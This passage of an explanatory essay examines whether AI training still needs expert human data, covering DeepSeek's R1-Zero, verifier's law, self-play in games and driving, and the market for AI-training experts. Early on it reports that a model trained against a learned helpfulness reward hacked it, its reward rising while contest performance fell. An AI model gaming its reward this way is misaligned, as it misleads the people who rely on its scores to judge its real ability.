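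ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compares the two models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles meant to be unlike anything a model has seen. R1-Zero scored 14% and R1 scored 15.8%. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, concluded that human expert labels are unnecessary for accurate reasoning in fields with strong verification, but still needed for reasoning that generalizes across fields.

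The near-tie between R1-Zero and R1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both models failed most of the puzzles, at a time when OpenAI's o3-preview had scored above 75%, and a test that hard for both may not show a difference between them. ARC Prize also equated supervised examples with human expert labelling, but a model had written most of R1's supervised examples in mathematics and code. The comparison therefore tested the effect of R1's additional training more than the effect of human expertise. That training did make R1 cheaper to run, at about 6,000 tokens a puzzle against 11,000 for R1-Zero. The claim about generality is better supported, because R1-Zero also scored low on following instructions and on general requests.

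### Where DeepSeek itself draws the line

Guo and colleagues expect machines trained this way to surpass people at "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier", however hard people find it. For other tasks, they call scaling up pure RL an open challenge, and the *Nature* supplement describes both RL and imitation as indispensable. Their work is the best evidence for dropping expert traces, but they do not claim that the result extends to writing.

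DeepSeek's caution comes from training a model against the learned reward model for helpfulness. The model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming-contest problems fell. DeepSeek found that fixed rules resisted this sort of reward hacking, as did a language model that compared an answer with a known correct one. The language model worked well only when the answer was a phrase or a sentence, and the method did not carry over to long-form writing, where there is no single correct text to compare with.

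A verifier also has to be fast enough to check thousands of failed attempts. Software projects come with tests, but DeepSeek did little RL on them because the tests took too long to run. R1-Zero resolved 43.2% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, hardly more than V3's 42.0%.

### Models that set their own problems

A developer can do without human-written problems by training a *proposer*, which sets problems, alongside a *solver*, which attempts them. In this form of self-play, the proposer does best when its problems are hard enough to teach the solver something but easy enough for it to solve, so the two are not quite opponents.

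In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a proposer writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. A solver must work out the output without running anything or, in another version, find an input that would produce a given output. No one needs to know the answer in advance, but people still supply the base model, the programming language and the types of puzzle. Running a program also shows only what it does, not whether anyone would want it.

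Tasks in a changing environment are harder to invent. A model that has only glanced at a simulated kitchen doesn't know which goals are possible there. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, solve this by making the proposer carry out its own task first. They used three text-based worlds: ALFWorld, a household; ScienceWorld, a setting for simple science tasks; and AppWorld, a collection of simulated phone apps. One round of training goes like this:

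1. The proposer explores the world and declares a task, such as cooling an apple and putting it on the table.
2. It performs the task, and the program saves a snapshot of the world after each part that the proposer marks as a subtask, and again at the end.
3. The world resets, and the solver receives only the description of the task.
4. The program compares the solver's final state with the last snapshot. A match earns 1, and a failed attempt earns the fraction of the subtask snapshots that the solver reached.

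If the solver succeeds on a share $p$ of its attempts, the proposer's reward is $1-|2p-1|$, plus small bonuses for including subtasks and using varied actions. Before bonuses, the reward is 1 for a task the solver completes half the time, 0.2 for one it completes 90% of the time, and 0 for an impossible one.

The partial credit helps GRPO learn from questions on which every attempt fails. With 16 attempts and a 5% chance of success on each, every attempt fails on 44% of questions. If four failed attempts at a task with three subtasks complete two, one, zero and zero subtasks, their rewards are 0.67, 0.33, 0 and 0. GRPO gives them weights of +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, so the solver learns from the better failures.

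| Tasks completed (%) | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| RL on human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

The AppWorld figures are for a model with 30 billion parameters, and the others are for one with 4 billion. In this comparison R-Zero, another proposer-solver method, treated the most common result among the solver's attempts as correct. Its weaker scores suggest how much a real check matters, although the methods also differ in other ways. In a separate trial, Liu and colleagues had the proposer write tasks without entering the world, and again used the most common result as the answer. The ScienceWorld model then scored 4.8%, slightly worse than before training.

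Human-written tasks still gave better results than self-set ones in all three worlds, though on AppWorld the gap was about the size of the measurement error. Training on both gave the best results. Some of that advantage may come from longer training, since the combined run had 200 steps of self-play before its 150 steps on human-written tasks. Even so, the large gain of almost 14 points on ScienceWorld suggests that self-set tasks currently work better as a supplement to human-written ones than as a replacement.

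People also supplied more than the table's labels imply. The models had already learned from human text, programmers built the three worlds, and Liu and colleagues wrote the rules for when two states count as the same, such as ignoring which of two identical apples the solver moved. In exchange, they didn't have to write tasks and tests. AppWorld's creators reported five months of human effort on generating its data. But the proposer's reward depends on difficulty, subtasks and variety, not on whether people would want the tasks done. This hardly matters in a kitchen simulator, but for Chiao's medical questions, choosing realistic problems was a large part of what the expert contributed.

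## The opposing case: work without a checkable answer still needs expert judgment

A program can compare a simulated kitchen with a saved snapshot, but nobody has a snapshot of a good reply to a worried patient. People who doubt that AI can do without experts start from this difference. Most of them accept that R1-Zero learned to reason without worked solutions, and they object only to stretching the result to other kinds of work. As premises, their argument is:

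1. RL improves a model only through the reward, so every attempt needs a score.
2. In open-ended work, the only standard available at training time is what competent practitioners would accept.
3. A reward for such work is therefore only as good as its match with what those practitioners accept.
4. So whoever writes the reward puts expert judgment back in, even if no expert ever writes an example for the model to copy.

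Research on rewards mostly supports the premise that many tasks lack a clear, checkable standard of success. According to *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), success in open-ended tasks is often ambiguous and has several dimensions, since an answer can be valid but incomplete, or complete but badly presented. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, concludes that verifiable-reward training fails for the vast majority of real-world tasks because no program can check them.

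*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports a more direct test. The experiments trained small models with RL, independently varying the training prompts and whether the reward came from a verifier or a reward model. Performance on open-ended requests improved substantially only with a reward model, and improved more when the training prompts were more open-ended. With a verifier, the gains levelled off whatever the prompts were. Since reward models learn from rankings of answers, this is roughly what the premises predict, at least for small models that answer in a single turn without reasoning at length first.

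*SARL* (2026) is a partial counterexample. It rewarded the shape of a model's reasoning, favouring a "small-world" structure (in network terms, tight clusters joined by short paths), and used no labels or rankings. The model's score on WildBench, a test made of real users' requests, rose from 29.91 to 40.26. So a reward can improve open-ended answers without containing anyone's opinion of them. However, a language model grades WildBench, so the measured improvement still depends on an AI's judgment. A reward for shape also can't distinguish safe medical advice from dangerous advice if both are equally well organized.

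The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because the argument explains where the standard comes from better than it shows that a company must keep paying for it. R1's helpfulness rankings came from an earlier DeepSeek model, so DeepSeek didn't have to hire experts to get whatever expert judgment the rankings contained.

### Verifier's law

Checking comes in degrees, so "no verifier" is too blunt. The best-known account is Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Wei, an AI researcher who has worked at Google and OpenAI, observes that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Fact-checking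 an essay can take longer than writing it, and a person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions. Here they are applied to a contest problem and to the patient with the tight chest (the applications are not Wei's):

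| Wei's condition | Contest problem with an answer key | Reply to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly: doctors would agree on urgency, less on tone or follow-up questions |
| Checking takes seconds | Yes | No, a doctor needs minutes |
| Many solutions can go through the check at once | Yes | Only with more doctors |
| The check tracks quality closely | Mostly, though a lucky guess passes | Less so, since two doctors may give different marks |
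| It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | No, each is right or wrong | Yes, roughly |

A doctor can rank twenty drafts by quality, which an answer key can't do. So experts can judge open-ended work, but their judgment is slow, expensive and open to dispute.

Preparation can make answers easier to check. An answer key makes contest answers trivial to check, and test cases do the same for many programming problems. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch soccer player, a list of famous ones speeds up checking but leaves some players out.

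This part of Wei's essay matters most for expert data because someone has to do the preparation. DeepSeek's collection had about 88,000 problems, so R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts average about 60 per problem, with one answer key or test suite for all 60. The human effort per attempt is tiny but not zero. Rubrics are an attempt to get the same saving in open-ended work.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks (standard tests) are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so this record consists almost entirely of checkable tasks and doesn't show how AI does on the rest. The law predicts slow progress where checks are poor, but it doesn't mention experts. To conclude that AI depends on them, one must also assume that only practitioners can supply the missing check.

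### How far checks can reach

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later worked on Tesla's driver-assistance system, reached nearly the same rule from the history of computing in *Verifiability* (2025). In the 1980s, he writes, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify the procedure, as in typing or bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether someone can verify the result, because a model can then practise. Practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and scores each one automatically. Karpathy expects models to improve quickly at such tasks, possibly surpassing top experts, and more slowly at creative and strategic work.

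Without such an environment, Karpathy thinks the skill may generalize from other training, which he treats as something to hope for, or the model can imitate people, which he considers a weaker method. Imitation requires records of experts doing the work, so his essay supports a continuing need for examples, whereas the argument from premises supports a need for graders. A developer could easily want both, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

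By April 2026, Karpathy was more optimistic about checking. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a talk whose transcript he had a language model clean up, he said that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent" and suggested a council of language models to judge writing. Yet he also complained that AI-written code often works but is bloated and brittle. He guessed that the developers' training has no reward for good taste, or not a good enough one. When he asked models to keep simplifying a small program for training a language model, they couldn't. He sees no fundamental obstacle to fixing this and thinks the companies just haven't got to it yet.

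One of Karpathy's examples suggests that checking a website is harder than Wei's Instagram case implies. He built an app that draws pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu, and his AI agent credited payments to users by matching email addresses. A customer who paid with one address and logged in with another could have lost the purchase. A layperson who tested the site with a single address would have concluded that it worked.

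Both sides can accept verifier's law. Silver and Sutton rely on it because their agents learn from measurable consequences, and DeepSeek's researchers limited their prediction to tasks that a verifier can evaluate. Skeptics use it to explain why progress came first in mathematics. The two sides disagree about how much work a good enough check can cover and whether that check still depends on expert judgment once someone has built it. A council of AI judges doesn't resolve either disagreement, because the judges learned what good writing is from people.

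Karpathy adds that progress also depends on what the companies care about, a point neither side emphasizes. Chess has a perfect verifier, but he attributes GPT-4's improvement at chess over GPT-3.5 to a large amount of chess data in its training text. If he is right, OpenAI improved its model's chess with something close to expert traces, even though AlphaZero had shown they were unnecessary for that game.

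### What the laboratories buy

AI companies buy a lot of expert judgment, as we would expect if open-ended work needs it. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026, a laid-off car journalist described spending 20 to 30 hours a week criticizing AI's attempts at news articles. Other experts write rubrics, and Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) turn such rubrics into rewards in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Companies also buy simulated workplaces. Mercor acquired Deeptune, whose team had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in, according to Foody (2026) in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. SemiAnalysis, in *rl environments and rl for science*, describes much of the work of building these environments as rote software engineering,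 such as copying existing websites.

Experts can't mark every answer, so companies also pay them to write rubrics that can be used to grade answers without them. If an expert needed five minutes to grade each of R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, the grading would take about 440,000 hours. At $111 an hour, Mercor's average rate according to Dagens PS in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, it would cost around $49 million, for a training run that cost $202,000.

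Nobody outside the industry knows its size. *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 feature, found no good statistics, only rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for that year, most of it from about five companies. In February 2026, Gold reported a $17 billion estimate from an analyst at PitchBook, which sells data on private companies to investors. Neither estimate comes from the buyers, who know the real figure, and investors in the suppliers benefit if the market looks large.

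Mercor's revenue is better documented, though still loosely. Bianet, a Turkish news site, put its annualized gross revenue at about $2 billion in June 2026, up from $760 million four months earlier. Dagens PS puts the earlier figure at $1 billion, while Gold put it at "over $500 million" in February. Mercor says on its website that it pays experts over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, so perhaps three quarters of its gross revenue goes to them.

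The headcounts vary even more. Mint reported that over 30,000 contractors were hired during 2025. By September 2026 Foody was claiming more than 100,000 experts, and in November he wrote that his network had more than five million, "getting paid to train frontier AI models". Five million people can't all be getting regular paid work, because at $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for the full-time work of about 6,300 people. Presumably most of them have signed up and are waiting for work.

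Recruiters advertise high rates even in fields with no right answers. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), listed up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and $120 for software engineers. Mint found up to $150 for poets. These are maximum rates from job advertisements, which are meant to attract applicants. Mercor's own compilation puts the average AI trainer at $31 an hour, a comparison that favors Mercor. The work is also unsteady. One contractor told Bianet that she went from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks.

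Reports from November 2026 show demand still rising. Mercor raised $750 million that month at a valuation of $20 billion, double its valuation a year earlier. Foody, who sells specialized knowledge, wrote that demand for it "compounds" as models improve, and he had earlier claimed that the laboratories wanted three to four times what Mercor could supply. *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (CNA, 2026) lists Nvidia, which sells the chips that such training runs on, among the investors.

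In China, where DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the six largest AI laboratories also buy from American data-labelling firms, spending about $500 million a year, according to a Forbes estimate reported by EconoTimes in *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers, according to two people with knowledge of the plan cited by The Information in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

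Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026; roughly, "The hidden underworld of large-model data") is the most useful report. It describes Chinese suppliers who repeatedly subcontract orders and deliver batches in which only the first 5% is careful work and the rest is padding. Buyers have responded by testing how much each supplier's data improves a model and blacklisting suppliers whose data adds nothing. These tests are stronger evidence of the data's value than any valuation, because buyers have every reason to find out if the data is useless.

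### What the spending can show

Measured gains from expert data, and current spending on it, show that the data helps under current methods, but not that it is necessary. AlphaGo, the strongest Go program in 2016, learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it a year later without them.

Spending on experts doesn't fit the argument from missing verifiers very neatly either. Foody told Gold that Mercor hires software engineers most, followed by people in finance, medicine and law. Software has some of the best automatic checks outside mathematics, so if companies paid experts only where checks were missing, software engineers would not top the list. Commercial value, which Karpathy stresses, probably explains as much of the ranking as verifiability does.

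It also matters whether the money buys expert traces or verifiers such as test suites, since R1-Zero needed only the verifiers. Most market totals combine the two, and EconoTimes notes that the Chinese estimate has no separate figure for RL environments. In a reply to Silver and Sutton, Scale AI predicted that human data would shift towards interactive environments rather than disappear. Scale sells human data and builds environments, so it has a commercial interest in that prediction. Still, Scale concedes a good deal, because Silver and Sutton wanted a move from examples to environments.

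Skeptics can fairly answer that building a simulated law office takes someone who knows law offices. Companies also have to keep buying that expertise. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, said he had written problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, and the latest ChatGPT answered them in half an hour. Palazzolo describes a similar difficulty at the top of the market in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*. As models improve, they stop learning from the old problems, and companies need harder ones from a shrinking group of people who can write them. Companies could end up paying a few experts a great deal, or models could end up setting their own problems because nobody else can.

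People disagree about how far self-play can get from a blank start in settings messier than a board game, and whether training on checked answers takes a model beyond what it learned from human text or only makes it more reliable. They also disagree about the quality of the checks, which differs between formal proofs, scientific experiments and software tests. For work that has no such check, they disagree about whether rubrics and AI judges can replace expert graders, and whether skill gained on checkable tasks carries over. In the professions, the outcome of a piece of work may be expensive to observe and may take years to appear, and competent people may still disagree about whether the work was good.

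## Where self-play from scratch works and where it fails

How far self-play can get from scratch depends heavily on the kind of game. Chess, shogi and Go are two-player *zero-sum* games, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Such games have a property that most human activities lack.

### Why a contest between two players is special

Every finite game of this kind has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, although it may have to choose moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy is to play each option a third of the time. To see why nobody can beat it, let $V(\pi,\sigma)$ be the first player's average result when she plays strategy $\pi$ and her opponent plays $\sigma$. A pair $(\pi^*,\sigma^*)$ is an *equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Since the opponent can only gain what the first player loses, any change he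 makes leaves her at least as well off:

$$V(\pi^*,\sigma)\ \ge\ V(\pi^*,\sigma^*)\quad\text{for every }\sigma$$

A program that plays $\pi^*$ gets at least the value on the right-hand side against any opponent. It doesn't need to know anything about the opponent, whose mistakes can only help it. If the program plays each side equally often, this minimum is an even score.

Self-play does not automatically find an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always learns to beat its latest copy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back again. Idealized versions of self-play avoid this cycle, for example by training against the average of all earlier strategies, and mathematicians have proved that they reach an equilibrium. Practical programs only approximate these versions.

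The approximation can still be very good in a game far too large to search. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe. All players write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at once, and a player often has more than $10^{20}$ possible combinations of orders. Random play almost never finds the good ones. In one position in the paper, only two actions would save Austria, and a random choice would hit one of them about once in a million tries.

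DORA, a program that plays Diplomacy, gets around this by improving orders that are already reasonable. On each turn, a network proposes candidate orders for every player. The program then changes the orders of units around a single location and keeps a change if it does better against what the other players are likely to do. It computes an approximate equilibrium for that turn, and training moves the network towards the result. In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA trained without any human games and scored 78% on average over 26 games against top human players, after a correction for luck.

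DeepMind had taken an easier route with AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, which also has a vast number of actions. AlphaStar learned from replays of human games before training against other versions of itself, and it reached Grandmaster level, the game's top rank. One-on-one StarCraft is zero-sum, so in principle AlphaStar didn't need human data to learn a style that works against people. The replays helped it find sensible actions to start from. DORA's result suggests that better exploration can sometimes replace expert traces in this role, though two-player Diplomacy is very different from StarCraft.

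### The holes that self-play leaves in Go

The guarantee applies to an exact equilibrium, which no Go program has found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, measured how much this matters by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns much as AlphaZero did. They trained an attacker only against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies.

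The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. It didn't learn to play Go well otherwise, and human amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 continuations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

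One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The trick worked even when the bot started with nine free stones, an advantage that would normally make a professional certain to win.

KataGo probably has this weakness because it learns from positions that arise when it plays itself. If neither side tries to trap the other's ring, the network gets almost no practice at judging rings. DORA was vulnerable too. A bot that Bakhtin and colleagues trained only to beat DORA won 90.5% of their two-player games, although exploiting a fixed opponent is easier in a game with simultaneous moves.

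Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three ways to fix KataGo's weakness, and new attackers beat all of them:

- KataGo's developer had begun starting a small fraction of its self-play games from hand-written ring positions. This made KataGo nearly immune to the original attacker, but a retrained one won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations per move.
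- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games at the same search depth.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, the type that language models use, and trained a new program by self-play. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

The third experiment makes it unlikely that the old network design was the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a program that only plays an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way has little incentive to explore. They can't rule out a general flaw in neural networks, since every program they tested was a neural network trained by self-play.

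Expert games would probably not have fixed this weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo widely since 2019 without anyone noticing it, so such rings must be rare in ordinary play. The people who improved KataGo's defence gave it starting positions, and it worked out good moves for itself. In language-model terms, they contributed problems rather than expert traces. Wang and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did. This remedy also needs no human games.

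### When two conventions work equally well

Even a perfect equilibrium is not enough when players have to cooperate. Suppose two cooks share a narrow kitchen with a counter in the middle. If both walk clockwise or both walk counterclockwise, each earns 1. If they choose different directions, they collide and each earns 0.

Let $p$ be the probability that a self-play program walks clockwise. With its copy, walking clockwise earns $p$ on average and walking counterclockwise earns $1-p$. If $p$ starts at 0.52, clockwise earns slightly more, so training raises $p$ until the program always walks clockwise. If $p$ starts at 0.48, the program ends up always walking counterclockwise. Either program scores a perfect 1 with its copy. If the people in a real kitchen walk clockwise, the clockwise program scores 1 with them and the counterclockwise program scores 0.

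More self-play can't fix this, because the program already gets a perfect score when it plays with itself. There is no good safe strategy either, since the highest average score a program can guarantee itself is 0.5, by flipping a coin. Neither the rules nor the reward specifies which convention people use, but a program could still learn it from its partner during the game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes agents that have to choose the same card as a partner and settle on one by tracking the partner's attention.

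Mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small examples. In the competitive game, a program chooses a branch where the opponent's best reply would leave it 3 points, but the opponent errs and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch worth 8 points if its partner plays well, but the partner errs and both get 1, the worst possible result.

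The guarantee doesn't hold in games with three or more players, even if the scores add up to zero, because two players can gain together at the expense of a third. Self-play can still succeed in these games. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs have beaten top professionals at six-player poker, but poker players don't form alliances, so poker has little room for rival conventions.

### Seven-player Diplomacy

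The seven players in the full version of Diplomacy compete for 34 supply centres, but they also have to cooperate. An attack often succeeds only if another unit supports it with an order that matches it exactly. In "no-press" Diplomacy, players can't talk, so allies have to guess each other's orders from shared habits.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA from scratch on this version too. They also trained a second agent by the same general method, but started it from networks trained on human games. They had one copy of each program play against six copies of another, so an even result would be 14.3%, or one seventh. SearchBot is an earlier program that had learned from human games.

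| Score of one copy (%) | against six SearchBots | against six DORAs | against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| DORA | 11.0 | – | 2.2 |
| Human-started agent | 36.3 | 3.2 | – |

DORA did slightly worse than an even share among programs that play like people, but SearchBot did far worse among DORAs, as we would expect if DORA had become skilled at a different convention. The clearest evidence comes from a second DORA that differed only in its random starting point. One copy of either scored 3% to 8% against six of the other, so even identical training led to incompatible habits. However, these matches were all between programs, and SearchBot is only a stand-in for human players.

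The human-started agent did best against SearchBot. Throughout its training, a network trained to imitate people proposed the candidate moves and was never updated, so reinforcement learning could only choose among human-like orders. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) continues in this direction, with agents that start from networks trained on human games. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, explain that this line of work also penalizes strategies that stray too far from human play, and that the resulting agents coordinate better with people.

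### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues tested how agents cooperate with real people in a simple version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait, and deliver the soup. They designed five kitchens and recorded 76 usable games played by pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They trained a rough imitation of a human player on part of this data, then used RL to train an agent to work with that imitation. Other agents learned only by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

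The self-play agents scored very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse when paired with an imitation of a human that no agent had trained with. Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with a different human imitation scored higher than both types of self-play agent in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In one ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents often moved only clockwise or only counterclockwise and kept bumping into their human partner until that person gave way.

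The people in these recordings were not experts, and some cooked slowly. The self-play agents lacked familiarity with ordinary human habits, so this result supports a need for human data but not for expert data.

Carroll and colleagues asked whether training a single agent on many different kitchens in the game Overcooked would make it learn more general ways of cooperating. Later studies tested similar ideas. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent, CoMeDi, to handle several conventions. In the ring kitchen, it was the only agent to score higher with people than an expert human partner did, although the result was only just significant ($p=0.045$). Plain self-play had found a convention that suited only about half of the situations in which conventions mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both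 the partners and the kitchens, and its agent beat earlier methods in a study with 73 people.

Training with varied self-play partners can prepare an agent for different ways of reaching a goal, but it doesn't reveal a person's goal. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a kitchen offers both onions and tomatoes, and onion soup takes fewer moves. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and an agent trained with many self-play partners spoils it because all of those partners made onion soup. The reward counted only points for soup, not the person's preferences.

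### Driving without human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that self-play can work for driving, which looks like a bad candidate because drivers must follow the same conventions as everyone else on the road. The team, at Apple, built a simulator called Gigaflow, in which copies of a single network control up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on one map. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in less than ten days on one eight-chip computer, without any human driving data.

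The program then beat the best previous systems on three standard driving tests, though it had trained on none of them and each rival had been built for a single test. On Waymax, a test based on recordings of real traffic, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that only five of these collisions were both avoidable and its fault. In longer simulated drives, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. The other cars in these tests followed fixed rules, sometimes along paths human drivers had taken, so the program never faced live human drivers.

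Gigaflow handled driving conventions by building them into the reward. The program earned reward for staying centred in its lane and aligned with it, and lost reward for running red lights and stop signs. The simulator varied the weights of these terms from car to car, so some drivers were cautious and a few drove against the traffic. This gave the program some of the variety in opponents that KataGo lacked.

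Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward minimalistic, whereas Cornelisse and colleagues count nine terms in it that someone had to tune individually. Nine terms are very little human input compared with millions of recorded journeys, but people had to know which nine to write, and most of them were already in traffic law. Few other professions have such explicit conventions.

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to avoid writing such rules. Their program earns +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A second network first learns to imitate a small amount of recorded driving, and self-play training then minimizes

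$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the ordinary self-play objective, $\tau$ is the imitating network, $\pi_\theta$ is the driver in training, and $o$ is what the driver observes. The last term is again a penalty on drift, here from the imitator, with weight $\lambda$. The researchers tested each driver among cars that replayed recorded human journeys.

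| Result in 10,000 test scenarios (%) | Self-play alone | With 30 minutes of driving | With 3 hours | Imitation of 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Left the road | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reached the goal with neither | 96.7 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 65.4 |

Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The remaining collisions were also milder, with 2.0% exceeding 15 mph, compared with 23.3% under self-play alone. But the driver left the road more than twice as often, and the share of journeys it completed cleanly barely changed. The human data seems to have made the program drive more carefully around other cars without making it more reliable overall. The other cars in the test were replayed from recordings and couldn't brake or swerve to avoid the program, so the test probably made the aggressive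 self-play driver look worse than it would in real traffic.

Other recent work supports both sides. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together without human examples, giving each type its own physics and rewards. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that self-play produces many dangerous situations that are almost absent from human recordings, which is a reason to prefer it for safety. But *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) worked towards reproducing Gigaflow with different software, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia, and its programs fell short of the original. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and it rewards the driver for resembling a large model of human driving.

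## Does training on checked answers go beyond what was learned from human text?

Gigaflow's driver learned without any human data, whereas R1-Zero started from a base model trained on human text. RL then raised R1-Zero's AIME score more than fourfold. RL may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or the base model may already have solved them occasionally, and RL made it do so most of the time. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, human text still limits what the model can do, even though nobody hired experts to write for it.

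### Giving the model many tries

One attempt per problem can't separate these explanations, so researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 5% of its attempts will score poorly on an ordinary test, which allows one attempt per problem. Given 64 attempts, it will succeed at least once about 96% of the time, because the chance of failing all 64 is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%. RL could therefore raise its success rate from 5% to 60% per attempt without enabling it to solve any new problems.

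RL could even shrink that set. Imagine a test of 100 problems, on each of which the base model has a 5% chance. After RL, the model has a 60% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20. The expected number of problems solved is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 48 |
| 8 | 34 | 80 |
| 32 | 81 | 80 |
| 128 | 100 | 80 |

The trained model is far ahead on one attempt, the two meet at about 32, and the base model wins after that.

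Pass@k doesn't measure usefulness, because someone with 128 answers still needs a verifier to find the right one. It also becomes meaningless when $k$ is astronomically large, because random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

### The curves cross

The best-known test of this kind is by Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which other groups had trained on checked answers, with the models those groups had started from. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually moved ahead. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained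 version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

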